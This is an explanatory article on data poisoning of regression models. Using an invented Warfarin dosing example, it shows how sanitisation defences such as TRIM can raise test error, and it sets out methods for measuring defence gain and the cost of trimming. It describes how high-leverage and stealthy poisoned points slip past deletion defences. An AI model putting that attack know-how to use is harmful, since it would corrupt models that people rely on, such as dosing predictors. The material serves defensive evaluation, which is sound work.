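# When removing suspected poisoned data makes a regression model worse

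## How poisoning and data removal act on a regression model

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to make the trained model predict badly. Regression models, which predict a number such as a house price or a drug dose, are vulnerable because their training data often come from many contributors or from sensors that outsiders can tamper with. A common defence, called sanitisation, is to delete the training points that look suspicious and fit the model to the rest. The defended model sometimes has a higher error on new data than the undefended model, which is the same model trained on all the data, including the poison.

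*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) found that removing suspected poisoned data can make a regression model worse. This happened with several well-known defences, in both linear models and neural networks. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) had already reported the effect with RONI, a defence that rejects training points that seem to worsen the model. RONI raised the error of poisoned linear models by 18% compared with no defence. The same paper introduced TRIM, a deletion method that brought the error to within 1% of an unpoisoned model's in all of its main tests. Whether deletion helps or harms a model depends largely on which points it removes.

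### How a few points move a fitted line

Warfarin, a blood thinner, is a standard example in this literature. Too high a dose causes bleeding, too low a dose allows clots, and the right dose varies widely between patients. In the data that Jagielski and colleagues used, weekly doses ranged from 15.5 mg at the tenth percentile to 52.5 mg at the ninetieth. Real dosing models have dozens of inputs, but an invented case with only one, body weight, is enough to show how poisoning and data removal affect a model.

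Suppose that five patients weigh 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 kg and do well on doses of 26, 29, 35, 39 and 46 mg a week. A residual is the gap between a point's recorded value and the model's prediction for it. Least squares picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. Here that line sets the dose in milligrams at half the weight in kilograms, and no residual is larger than 1 mg. The line is judged by its test error, which is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared residuals, on clean points that were not used to fit it. If five new patients of the same weights need exactly 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 mg, the line predicts every dose exactly and its test error is zero.

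Squaring the residuals makes the method fragile. A residual of 30 mg adds 900 to the sum, as much as 900 residuals of 1 mg, so the least squares line will fit many points poorly if that shrinks one large residual. *Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) states that the effect of one case on the least squares objective is unbounded.

Now an attacker adds a sixth record, so the poisoned share ε (poisoned points divided by all training points) is one in six. The attacker can falsify the dose, so that a 70 kg patient appears with 65 mg instead of 35. Or the attacker can falsify the weight, so that a 50 kg patient who correctly takes 25 mg appears to weigh 110 kg. Both records lie 30 mg from the clean line. The false dose raises the whole line by 5 mg without changing its slope. The false weight nearly flattens the line, reducing its slope from 0.5 to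 0.07, and the model then predicts 34 mg for a 90 kg patient who needs 45 mg. Test error rises from zero to 25 with the false dose and to 41 with the false weight.

The reason is leverage, which measures how strongly a point can pull the fitted line because its input values are unusual. For a line fitted to N points, a point with input x has

$$\text{leverage} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2}$$

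where x̄ is the average input. If someone shifts that point's recorded value, the leverage is the fraction of the shift by which the line moves at that spot. The false dose sits at the average weight and has a leverage of 1/6, so the line moves 5 of the 30 mg towards it. The false weight has a leverage of 0.64, and the line moves 19 of the 30 mg.

These are the residuals in milligrams, recorded dose minus predicted dose, after each fit:

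| Record | Clean data only | With the false dose added | With the false weight added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, 26 mg | 1 | −4 | −5.4 |
| 60 kg, 29 mg | −1 | −6 | −3.1 |
| 70 kg, 35 mg | 0 | −5 | 2.1 |
| 80 kg, 39 mg | −1 | −6 | 5.4 |
| 90 kg, 46 mg | 1 | −4 | 11.7 |
| Poisoned record | none | 25 | −10.7 |

The record with the false dose has the largest residual, so deleting the record with the largest residual removes the false one. With the false weight, the same rule deletes a real patient's record, because the false record pulls the line so close to itself that the patient who weighs 90 kg has the largest residual.

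Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, call a point with ordinary inputs and a wrong value a vertical outlier, and a point with unusual inputs that breaks the general pattern a bad leverage point. A good leverage point also has unusual inputs but follows the pattern, like a real 110 kg patient on 55 mg. A plot shows which is which when there is one input, but nobody can check many inputs by eye, and ordinary residuals are a poor guide because bad leverage points pull the fit towards themselves.

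Published attacks use both routes. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) describes an attack that copies the inputs of real records and sets the recorded value to the far end of its permitted range. Jagielski and colleagues' strongest attacks mostly adjust inputs and recorded values together in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error. In ordinary least squares, the recorded value's component of that direction is proportional to the poisoned model's prediction at the poisoned point minus the clean model's, so the attack keeps moving the value in the direction the line has already moved.

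With a poisoned share of 20% in real Warfarin data, Jagielski and colleagues changed the dose predicted by a LASSO model (linear least squares plus a penalty on large weights) by 139% or more for half of the patients. Müller and colleagues added only 2% poison, about as much data as one of the dataset's 59 contributors supplied on average (1.7%). The median of seven models' mean absolute errors rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the rate of acceptable predictions, those within 20% of the right dose, fell by 21%.

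### TRIM, step by step

TRIM is the deletion method that later studies test most often. It takes the N training points and p, the number of those points that are poisoned, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Choose N − p points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every training point under that model, including the points left out of the fit.
3. Keep the N − p points with the smallest residuals and set the other p aside.
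4. Refit the model to the points just kept, and return to step 2. Stop when the loss on the kept points no longer changes.

A point set aside in one round can come back in the next, so the deletion is final only when the procedure stops. The removal share q, the fraction of all training points that the defence deletes, is p/N and stays fixed throughout. In symbols, TRIM looks for the model parameters θ and the retained subset I that together solve

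$$\min_{\theta,\,I}\; L(D^{I},\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |I| = N-p$$

Here D with the superscript I is the retained data, and L is the training loss, which is the MSE on those points plus a penalty on large weights if the model uses one.

Trying every subset is impractical, since there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose 80 points out of 100. Alternating between choosing a subset and fitting a model avoids this search because each step is easy by itself. The best subset for a given model consists of the points with the smallest residuals, and the best model for a given subset is the ordinary fit. Neither step can increase the loss, so the procedure must eventually stop. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, it took a few dozen rounds at most, and about 0.02 seconds on the Warfarin data. But it may stop at a solution that is only better than its neighbours, and the paper's formal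 bound on the remaining error covers only the best solution overall.

The six-patient example with the false weight illustrates this. Suppose the defender knows that exactly one record is false, so TRIM keeps five of the six. There are six possible random starts, each leaving out one record. If the start leaves out the false record, the first fit is the clean line, the false record has a residual of 30 mg, and TRIM correctly deletes it. The other five starts include the false record, and in all five TRIM ends up deleting the 90 kg patient and keeping the false record. The final line then slopes slightly downwards and predicts 30.5 mg for a 90 kg patient, compared with 34 mg for the undefended line. Test error is 71, compared with 41 with no defence.

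TRIM fails in this case because its search does not get from the bad solution to the good one. Its objective ranks the two correctly, since the squared residuals of the retained points add up to 144 in the bad solution and 4 in the good one. Statisticians had partly solved this problem long before TRIM, in the method from which TRIM descends.

That method is least trimmed squares (LTS), which Hubert and colleagues trace to Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*. LTS minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals instead of the sum of all of them:

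$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{h} r_{(i)}^{2}(\theta)$$

where the squared residuals stand in order from smallest to largest. If h equals N − p and the loss has no penalty term, this is TRIM's objective in another notation. The usual algorithm for LTS also alternates between choosing the subset and refitting. A typical choice is h = 0.75N, which lets the fit withstand up to 25% of outlying cases. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge the inspiration and describe their contribution as bringing trimmed fitting, for linear models with a penalty, to data that an attacker has corrupted on purpose. The combination with a penalty already existed as well: *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* (2013) joined LTS to the LASSO five years earlier.

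As published, TRIM omits two steps that are common in LTS practice. It uses one random start, while LTS software tries many. The implementation in *RobPy* (2024), a Python package for robust statistics, refines each start and keeps the result with the lowest objective. In the dosing example, twenty starts would include the good one about 97% of the time. TRIM also returns the trimmed fit without the reweighting step that LTS users tend to add, which readmits every point that does not look like an outlier relative to the trimmed fit and then fits the model again.

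### What removal takes for granted

Deleting the points with the largest residuals assumes that poisoned points have larger residuals than clean ones, that the defender knows roughly how many points are poisoned, and that the clean points deleted by mistake do not matter. Each assumption can fail. In the dosing example, the defender knew roughly how many points were poisoned, but the other two assumptions were false.

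The assumption about residuals comes from LTS. Klouda (2010), in *BSA*, explains that contaminating points lie outside the main bulk of the data and therefore have bigger residuals. That holds for residuals measured from the clean line, but the defender has only a line fitted to data that may contain poison. Hubert and colleagues warn that the most harmful outliers, especially when there are several, can pull a model so far toward them that it fits them well. They illustrate this masking effect with an industrial example from outlier detection rather than regression. Philips had measured 677 metal parts for television sets, and the standard distance measure showed only a few isolated outliers. A robust version showed that the whole run of parts from 491 to 565 deviated strongly.

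Jagielski and colleagues expected some poisoned points to survive, but argued that these would be close to the clean ones and contribute little to the poisoning. This is reasonable for a single point but weaker for many. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that an attacker who has found a flaw in one model of sensor can often corrupt many identical sensors with almost no extra effort, and can then use many small changes to do what would otherwise take a few conspicuous ones. In an artificial example with one input, they only capped how extreme the poisoned values could be. TRIM removed several clean points and none of the poisoned ones, and its line ended up further from the line fitted to clean data than the undefended line was.

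TRIM takes the number of poisoned points as an input, but in practice the defender doesn't know it. This is Müller and colleagues' main objection to the original evaluation, which they say relied on an oracle. They poisoned three datasets at 4%, ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%, and found that test error rose when the guess was above or below 4%. Guessing too low leaves poison in the data, while guessing too high makes TRIM delete clean points, because it always removes the full number specified.

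The harm from losing those clean points is the hardest of the three to judge. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) notes that LTS loses efficiency, meaning precision for a given amount of data, because it has to remove a fixed number of points even if they are not outliers. Losing a random sample of clean points would often do modest harm, but TRIM removes the clean points that the current model fits worst. When poison has shaped that model, these tend to be the points that contradict the poison. In the dosing example, the 90 kg patient was the best evidence in the data that heavy patients need more Warfarin. Removing that record left the false patient as the only one above 80 kg. Müller and colleagues describe a related problem on real data, where excessive trimming makes the model learn from a distribution that no longer matches the one on which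 it has to perform.

Some methods keep every point and give suspicious ones less weight instead of deleting them. The best known is Huber regression, which penalises large residuals in proportion to their size rather than their square. A clean point that is wrongly suspected still influences the fitted line, but so does a poisoned one. Down-weighting can also make the model worse. In Jagielski and colleagues' tests, Huber regression raised the error to as much as 3.28 times that of the undefended model, a far worse result than RONI's 18% increase.

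## How to tell whether a defence has made the model worse

To find out whether a defence backfired, compare the test error of the defended model with that of the undefended model. Defence gain expresses the difference as a percentage:

$$\text{defence gain} = 100\times\frac{\text{undefended test error}-\text{defended test error}}{\text{undefended test error}}$$

A gain of 25% means the defence removed a quarter of the undefended model's error, and a negative gain means it increased the error. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report gains in normalised error, which is the MSE divided by the average squared value in the test set. The divisor is the same for both models, so plain MSE gives the same percentage.

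In the dosing example with the false weight, TRIM raised the test error from 41 to 71, a gain of roughly −70%. Huber regression's worst result was an error 3.28 times the undefended model's, a gain of 100 × (1 − 3.28) = −228%.

A gain can never exceed 100% but has no lower limit, so averages across datasets are hard to interpret. A defence that halves the error on one dataset (a gain of 50%) and doubles it on another (−100%) has an average gain of −25%, although the halving and doubling cancel out as ratios. Listing the gain for each dataset is safer.

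Some evaluations compare the defended model with a model trained on clean data rather than with the undefended model. That comparison shows how much damage remains after the defence, but if the poison did little harm, it can hide the fact that the defence made the model worse. Suppose a model has an error of 1.00 on clean data, 1.05 with poison and no defence, and 1.08 with the defence. The defended model's error is only 8% higher than the clean model's, but it is also about 3% higher than the undefended model's, a gain of −3%.

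The choice of error measure can also affect whether a model appears better or worse. When Müller and colleagues added 2% poison to the Warfarin data, the mean absolute error of Huber regression rose from 8.40 to 8.46, but the rate of acceptable doses improved by about 1%. Effects this small may be noise, but an evaluator who picks the measure after seeing the results can often find one that makes the defence look better.

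### The comparison, step by step

A full test needs data that the defender trusts and then poisons deliberately, because some of the steps require knowing which points are false.

1. Split the data into training points and test points, and poison only the training points.
2. Fit the undefended model to every training point, poison included.
3. Run the defence on the same poisoned training set, and fit the same kind of model to the points that remain.
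4. Delete exactly the poisoned points, and fit the model again.
5. Delete as many points as the defence did, but at random, and fit the model again. Do this about twenty times and average the test errors.
6. Measure every model on the same clean test points, and count the clean and the poisoned points that the defence deleted.
7. Repeat everything on other random splits of the data, and also with no poison at all.

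The random removal in step 5 is a suggestion, not an established part of these evaluations. It separates the effect of choosing particular points from the effect of simply having fewer. In the dosing example, where each deletion removes one record of six, the four models have these test errors:

| Model | Test error |
|---|---|
| Undefended | 41 |
| Defended (TRIM, from any of its five bad starts) | 71 |
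| Exact removal of the false record | 0 |
| Random removal of one record, averaged over all six choices | 44 |

The gap of 41 between the undefended model and exact removal is the damage done by the poison, and roughly the most that a deletion defence can repair. Random removal does 3 worse than the undefended model. It leaves the poisoned share unchanged on average, so this loss comes from fitting the line to fewer records. TRIM deletes the same number of records as random removal but does 27 worse, entirely because of which records it deletes.

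The gap of 71 between the defended model and exact removal combines the effects of two mistakes, because the defence kept a poisoned point and deleted a clean one. Fitting another model to the points the defence kept, minus any surviving poison, separates these effects. In the dosing example, this leaves the four real patients who weigh 50 to 80 kg, and the test error is only 0.75, so losing the 90 kg patient does almost no harm by itself. Keeping the false record without deleting any real patients gives 41, as in the undefended model. The two mistakes together give 71 because the deleted patient had been limiting how far the false record pulled the line down.

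Counting the deleted points gives a quicker check. Let π be the fraction of the deleted points that are poisoned. After a defence deletes a share q of the training set, the poisoned share changes from ε to

$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon - q\pi}{1-q}$$

which is higher than ε whenever π is lower than ε. If 100 of 1,000 training points are poisoned and a defence deletes 100 points, it concentrates the poison unless at least 10 of its deletions hit poisoned points. Passing this check does not prove that the defence helped, since a few of the deleted clean points may have mattered more than all the poison removed with them. For methods that reduce weights instead of deleting points, the gain formula applies unchanged. The equivalent of random removal is to shuffle the weights among the points.

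The effect of removing exactly the poisoned points depends on how the attack works. Müller and colleagues add poison to a complete dataset, so deleting it restores the original training set. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues replace clean points with poisoned ones. When they poison 45% of the training set, even a perfect defence would leave only 55% of the original points. Anyone who compared the resulting model with the one from before the attack would be blaming the defence for a loss it could not prevent.

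The models should also share the same input scaling and the same penalty on large weights, or the same procedure for choosing them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues scale the data with the mean and standard deviation of the clean training points, and leave the effect of poisoning on the scaling to future work. A real defender has to compute the scaling from data that may contain poison, so a rehearsal should too.

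Müller and colleagues argue that a defence should not spoil a clean dataset, because a defender does not know whether an attack has taken place. This is a reason to include a run without poison. In that run, the undefended model is the same as the model after exact removal, and the gap between it and the defended model shows how much harm false alarms do.

Müller and colleagues' Warfarin test comes close to this design. They compared models trained on clean data, on data with 2% poison, and on the same poisoned data after a variant of TRIM that estimates how much to delete. The defence brought the median of the seven models' mean absolute errors back to 8.51, compared with 8.49 on clean data. Support vector regression had an error of 10.85 on clean data, 12.52 on poisoned data and 11.19 after the defence, so the defence removed about four-fifths of the error that the poison had added. The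 neural network had a lower error after the defence (9.86) than on clean data (10.05), which may be because the defence deleted some ordinary bad records along with the poison, or may be chance.

Several splits are needed to judge differences of that size. The gain should be computed within each split before averaging, because some splits are harder than others for every model. Suppose five splits give undefended errors of 0.75, 0.90, 1.00, 1.10 and 1.25, and defended errors of 0.79, 0.94, 1.05, 1.13 and 1.29. The defence made the model worse in all five, although the difference between the averages, 1.00 and 1.04, is small compared with the spread between splits. Splits of one dataset share many points, so agreement across five splits is weaker evidence than agreement across five separate datasets. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues average their results over ten splits. TRIM also needs several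 random starts per split.

A defender who already uses a defence on live data cannot do exact removal or count the poisoned points. They can still use the undefended model, the defended model and random removal, and a set of trusted test points is enough to compute the gain.

### Training error and poisoned validation data

A fall in training error after deletion is not evidence that the defence worked. TRIM keeps the points that the model fits best, so the training error on the retained points falls almost automatically, whether the deleted points were poisoned or clean. When TRIM deletes the 90 kg patient in the dosing example, the training MSE drops from 54 to 29 even though the test error rises.

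Müller and colleagues observed the same divergence on Warfarin data with 4% poison. The training error of a nonlinear kernel ridge regression model fell by several orders of magnitude once TRIM removed at least as many points as were poisoned. When TRIM removed more, the training error fell slightly further while the test error rose. Training error can still help to choose between two TRIM runs that keep the same number of points, but not to establish that either run is better than no defence.

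The usual remedy is to hold back part of the data as a validation set and choose the settings with the lowest error on it. This fails if the validation set comes from the same source as the training set. Müller and colleagues assume that any validation split of a single untrusted dataset will contain poison, and conclude that conventional validation is unsuitable for choosing how much data to delete.

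The problem is not just extra noise. Suppose that the validation set in the dosing example contains the five new patients and one more false record like the first, a supposed 110 kg patient on 25 mg. The models then have these errors:

| Model | MSE on the five clean patients | MSE with the false record included |
|---|---|---|
| Exact removal | 0 | 150 |
| Undefended | 41 | 54 |
| Defended (TRIM, bad start) | 71 | 63 |

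The perfect model now has by far the highest error, because it alone does not fit the false record. A defender who used this set to tune the share of data to remove would delete nothing, and an evaluator who used it as a test set would compute a gain of −180% for a deletion that was exactly right. It is therefore worth checking where the test points came from before concluding that a defence has made the model worse.

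Carnerero-Cano and colleagues examined this problem earlier, in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023). Without a trusted dataset, poison can reach both the training and validation data in every split. If the defender validates on some trusted points, ordinary tuning of the penalty on large weights can reduce the effect of an attack without a specialised defence.

### When a defence is worth its cost

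A defence can raise the error on clean data and still be a sensible choice. Anscombe made this point about outliers in *Rejection of Outliers* (1960), where he suggested that rules for rejecting data are like insurance policies rather than significance tests. The premium is the extra error when the data are sound, and the payout is the error avoided when they contain bad points.

Consider an invented case in which the comparison above gave these test errors:

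| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Defended | 1.08 | 1.20 |

The defence costs 0.08 if there is no attack and saves 0.40 if there is one. If the probability of an attack is P, the expected error is 1.00 + 0.60P without the defence and 1.08 + 0.12P with it. The defence lowers the expected error only if

$$P > \frac{0.08}{0.08+0.40} = \frac{0.08}{0.48} \approx 17\%$$

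The defender only needs to judge whether P is above or below the threshold. But the threshold is uncertain because it is calculated from uncertain measurements. If the defence's harm on clean data could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.12, the threshold lies between 9% and 23%.

This calculation treats all attacks alike. Suppose instead that some attacks are stealthy, keeping their points close to the clean data, and that the defence raises the error under these attacks from 1.30 to 1.45. If half of all attacks are stealthy, the average reduction in error under attack falls from 0.40 to 0.125, and the threshold rises from 17% to 39%. If more than about 73% of attacks are stealthy, the defence increases the expected error however likely an attack is.

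Expected error may be the wrong criterion where large errors do disproportionate harm, as they can with drug doses. A defender can adjust for this by counting each unit of error avoided under attack as k units. In the original case, without the stealthy attack, the threshold becomes 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.40k), which is about 6% for k = 3. A defender who cares only about the worst case would compare the highest errors, 1.60 without the defence and 1.20 with it, and choose the defence however unlikely an attack was. Adding the stealthy attack raises the defended model's worst error to 1.45, which is still below 1.60, so this defender would make the same choice even though the defence backfires against that attack.

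However, the worst case must include attacks designed to beat the defence. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), judge sanitisation by an upper limit on the test loss that any attacker could cause. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues design their attacks against an undefended model, and acknowledge that an attacker who knew the defence might do more damage. If the 1.20 and 1.45 in the invented case came from attacks designed against an undefended model, they would not show how bad the defended model could get. If an attack tailored to the defence could raise the defended model's error to 1.70, and no attack could push the undefended model's error above 1.60, a defender who cares only about the worst case would do better to leave the data alone.

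## Choosing how much to remove, and what good data is worth

A defence that always removes a fixed share of the data deletes clean points even when there has been no attack. Removing them makes the model less precise, so its coefficients vary more from one training sample to the next. It can also bias the model, so that its predictions consistently miss in the same direction. A larger dataset reduces the loss of precision but not the bias.

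### The loss of precision

Take clean data, a correct linear model and Gaussian noise. Deleting a random 10% of the points multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Deleting the 10% with the largest residuals, refitting and repeating until the fit settles, as TRIM does, multiplies it by about 1.8. For any removal share q, the multiplier is approximately

$$\frac{\text{variance after repeated trimming}}{\text{variance of least squares}}\approx\frac{1}{(1-q)-2c\,\varphi(c)}$$

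Here φ is the normal density and c is the residual cut-off, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A share q of the noise lies beyond ±c. For q = 10%, c is 1.64 and φ(c) is 0.103.

The formula is easiest to derive for a model that predicts the same number for every point. Let the true value be 0 and the noise have a standard deviation of 1.

1. Suppose the current estimate is too high by a small amount d. Trimming then keeps the points between d − c and d + c, instead of those between −c and c.
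2. This shifted window gains a strip of width d near c and loses a strip of the same width near −c. Each strip holds a fraction dφ(c) of the points. Gaining values near c and losing values near −c both raise the sum of the kept values, in total by 2cφ(c)d per training point.
3. Only a fraction 1 − q of the points remain, so the new estimate inherits a fraction ρ = 2cφ(c)/(1 − q) of the old error. It also has a sampling error s of its own, which is the sum of the values within c of the truth, divided by N(1 − q).
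4. The rounds settle when the error stops changing, so d = ρd + s. Solving for d gives s/(1 − ρ), which is the same sum divided by N[(1 − q) − 2cφ(c)].
5. Each point contributes its value to that sum if it lies within c of the truth, and zero otherwise. For Gaussian noise the variance of this contribution is also (1 − q) − 2cφ(c). Call it A. The variance of d is then NA/(NA)², or 1/(NA), compared with 1/N for least squares.

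The same steps apply to a regression, where the inputs weight each point's noise. Every coefficient has the same multiplier as long as the noise does not depend on the inputs.

| Removal share q | Cut-off c | Multiplier, random deletion | Multiplier, repeated trimming | Share of the data that would give least squares the same precision as trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.58 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 92% |
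| 5% | 1.96 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 72% |
| 10% | 1.64 | 1.11 | 1.78 | 56% |
| 20% | 1.28 | 1.25 | 2.86 | 35% |
| 40% | 0.84 | 1.67 | 7.77 | 13% |

Trimming increases the variance much more than random deletion does because which points stay depends on the fitted line. If a defender knew the true line and kept the 60% of points closest to it, the multiplier would be 0.36, which is better than least squares on all the data. In practice, the defender measures residuals from an estimated line. If that line is too high, trimming keeps too many high points, and at q = 40%, 79% of the error in each round carries over to the next. This feedback makes the final error 4.7 times as large and its variance about 22 times as large, which raises the multiplier from 0.36 to 7.8.

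Most of the harm therefore comes from repeating the trimming. If the first fit is least squares on all the points, the same recursion gives a multiplier of 1.3 after one round of 40% trimming, 4.3 after five rounds and 6.6 after ten.

These results agree with the statistical literature. Johansen and Nielsen (2011), in *Asymptotic theory for iterated one-step Huber-skip estimators*, studied a procedure that deletes points with large residuals, refits and repeats. The Huber-skip in the title counts a point fully if its residual is within the cut-off and ignores it otherwise, unlike Huber regression, which keeps every point. For symmetric noise, they find that the limiting variance of the coefficients is the least squares variance times

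$$\frac{\tau_2}{(\psi-\xi_1)^2}$$

where ψ is the share kept, τ₂ is the variance contribution from step 5, and ξ₁ is 2c times the noise density at c. Gaussian noise makes τ₂ equal to ψ − ξ₁, which gives the simpler formula above. Johansen and Nielsen point out that Víšek derived the same limit for least trimmed squares in 2006, and that Huber had conjectured it in 1964 for the case without inputs. More recently, *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression* (2026) extended the link between repeated deletion and the Huber-skip to instrumental variables regression, a method for inputs that are correlated with the noise.

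LTS usually keeps 75% of the points, which gives a multiplier of 3.6. This helps explain why LTS users add the reweighting step that TRIM omits.

### Why small datasets lose more

A larger coefficient variance matters only as far as it affects predictions. If the noise has variance σ² and the test inputs resemble the training inputs, a linear model with k coefficients, including the intercept, has an expected test error of about

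$$\sigma^2\left(1+V\,\frac{k}{N}\right)$$

where V is the multiplier from the table, or 1 for the undefended model. The first term is noise that no model can predict. The second is the error from estimating the coefficients, so trimming does more damage when there are many coefficients per training point.

This ratio varies widely across the datasets that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used. Boston Housing has 13 inputs, hence 14 coefficients, and 253 training points. Appliances, which concerns household energy use, has 17 coefficients and 9,868 training points. The following gains are the formula's predictions for each dataset's dimensions, not experimental results, and they assume that the data are clean, the noise is Gaussian and the linear model is correct.

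| Dataset | Coefficients | Training points | Random deletion of 40% | Trimming 10% | Trimming 20% | Trimming 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 14 | 253 | −3.5% | −4.1% | −9.7% | −35% |
| Loan | 89 | 3,361 | −1.7% | −2.0% | −4.8% | −17% |
| Heart Disease | 29 | 1,599 | −1.2% | −1.4% | −3.3% | −12% |
| Appliances | 17 | 9,868 | −0.1% | −0.1% | −0.3% | −1.2% |

Trimming 40% of Boston Housing leaves 152 points, but they determine the coefficients only as precisely as least squares would with about 33 points. Trimming the same share of Appliances does little harm. The damage depends on the number of coefficients as well as the number of points. Trimming harms Loan more than Heart Disease, even though Loan has twice as many points, because it also has three times as many coefficients.

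These are all large-sample approximations, and they are least reliable for Boston Housing, where the predicted loss is largest. With so few points, the rounds may stop early because no point moves between the kept and removed sets, which would make the actual loss smaller. A penalty on large weights also reduces the loss because it makes the coefficients vary less.

### When trimming costs little or nothing

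The multiplier depends on the shape of the noise. Double-exponential noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. For this noise, Johansen and Nielsen's general formula gives a multiplier of 0.90 for trimming 10% and 0.96 for trimming 20%, so deleting clean points makes the coefficients more precise. At 40% the multiplier is 1.20, which is worse than no trimming but better than random deletion.

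This does not contradict the Gauss–Markov theorem, under which least squares has the lowest variance of any linear unbiased estimator when the errors are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal finite variance. Trimming is not linear, because it uses the recorded values to decide which points to delete, and a linear estimator's weights cannot depend on those values. Zuo and Zuo (2025), in *On the super-efficiency and robustness of the least squares of depth-trimmed regression*, argue that a related trimming method can match or beat the efficiency of least squares under the theorem's conditions. When the noise is exactly Gaussian, no unbiased method, linear or not, has lower variance than least squares.

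Noise spread evenly over a fixed interval is the other extreme. Johansen and Nielsen note that each round then carries over all of the previous error, so the effect of the starting point never fades and their result does not apply.

Their theory also assumes that there are no outliers and that the first fit is reasonably close to the truth. Once the data contain poison, no single table can show how much trimming loses. Berenguer-Rico and Nielsen (2025) explain in *Least Trimmed Squares* that, under the traditional model of contamination, the large-sample behaviour of LTS depends on quantities that the analyst does not know. In *Least Trimmed Squares Asymptotics* (2023), they avoid this problem by assuming that the outliers' errors are extreme relative to those of the good observations. Standard inference then works after trimming, even with unusual inputs.

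That second model describes the best case for a defender, which an attacker has every reason to avoid. If every poisoned point lies further from the true line than every clean point, a defence that deletes the right number can remove all of the poison and nothing else. Any further deletions come from the tails of the clean data, which harms the model roughly as much as the first table shows.

### Bias from deleting rare clean points

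When the noise is symmetric, trimming deletes high and low points equally often, so it makes predictions less precise without pushing them up or down. If the unusual clean points lie mostly on one side, trimming also biases the model.

Suppose a clean training set has 90 zeros and 10 tens, the test set has the same mix, and the model can only predict one number for every point. The undefended model predicts the mean, 1. Its squared error is 1 on each zero and 81 on each ten, an average of 9. Trimming 10% removes all the tens, whichever 90 points TRIM starts from, so the model predicts 0. Its squared error is then 0 on each zero and 100 on each ten, an average of 10. The gain is −11% even though there is no attack, and it would be the same with a million points in the same proportions.

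The mean is the best single prediction under squared error, and any other prediction adds the square of its distance from the mean to the mean squared error. The ranking reverses under mean absolute error, which is 1.8 for the undefended model and 1.0 for the trimmed one. Someone who wants to be close to the typical case might prefer to predict 0, but that doesn't work for budgeting the total, because the trimmed model forecasts a total of zero.

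**Skewed noise** has the same effect in a less extreme form. Repair bills, hospital stays and waiting times tend to include many small values and a few large ones. If such values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, repeated trimming deletes only the largest:

| Removal share q | Prediction after trimming (true mean 1) | Defence gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.84 | −2.5% |
| 10% | 0.74 | −6.5% |
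| 20% | 0.60 | −16% |
| 40% | 0.39 | −37% |

These figures assume unlimited data, so they don't include any loss of precision. A dataset as large as Appliances would lose only 0.3% from trimming 20% if its noise were Gaussian, but 16% if its noise were exponential. If skewed noise is unrelated to the inputs, trimming shifts only the intercept. If the noise also grows with an input, as it might when larger buildings have more variable repair bills, trimming removes mainly large buildings with high bills, which flattens the slope too.

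**Curved relations** cause trouble for trimming even without noise. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the recorded value is 0 for every input up to 0.8, then rises steadily to 10 at an input of 1. The least squares line fits badly, with a test error of 3.4, but it does slope upwards, at 5.2. Trimming 20% eventually deletes the whole rising section, because a flat line at 0 fits the other 80% perfectly. Test error rises to 6.7, a gain of −95%. The deleted points are the only evidence that the model has the wrong shape. A model that could bend at 0.8 would fit them exactly, so they would no longer look suspicious.

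**Rare groups** can be harmed in the same way as the tens in the first example. If the ten tens are patients with an uncommon condition, trimming raises their squared error from 81 to 100 and lowers everyone else's from 1 to 0. The overall error rises by only 1, so an evaluator who looks only at the average will miss most of the harm to the group. If the group were 1% of the data instead of 10%, the overall gain would be about −1%, which variation between test splits could easily hide. An input that records the condition would largely solve the problem, since a linear model could then predict 10 for these patients and 0 for the rest. Computing the gain separately for groups that matter takes little extra work, although small groups need more test points than an overall average does.

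### What happens when the defender guesses wrong

In a 2020 test, Müller and colleagues showed that TRIM's error rises when the assumed amount of poison is too high or too low. They used data on Warfarin doses, loans and house prices, added poison equal to 4% of the clean training points (3.8% of the combined training set), and raised the assumed amount from 0% to 10% in steps of 2 percentage points.

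A guess of 0% deletes nothing, so the result is the undefended model. The experiment would show that excessive trimming can be worse than none only if the error at a guess of 6%, 8% or 10% exceeded the error at 0%. Müller and colleagues do not claim that it did, and conclude only that overestimating is worse than guessing correctly. They plot the errors as an average over the datasets without listing the values. The experiment shows that the removal share matters, but it is not evidence that TRIM made a poisoned model worse than no defence.

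A rough calculation suggests that lost precision alone was unlikely to cause such a reversal in this experiment. With a guess of 10%, TRIM deletes 9.1% of the training set. If that includes all the poison, it also includes about 5.5% of the clean points, and losing them multiplies the coefficient variance by 1.4 under Gaussian noise. The Warfarin data have 177 inputs and would provide about 3,300 training points under the split Müller and colleagues use in their main evaluation, so the test error of an ordinary linear model would rise by about 2%. By comparison, the same attack at 4% poisoning doubled the MSE of most models on average across 26 datasets. Bias could add to the harm from overestimating, but it would have to be large to match that doubling.

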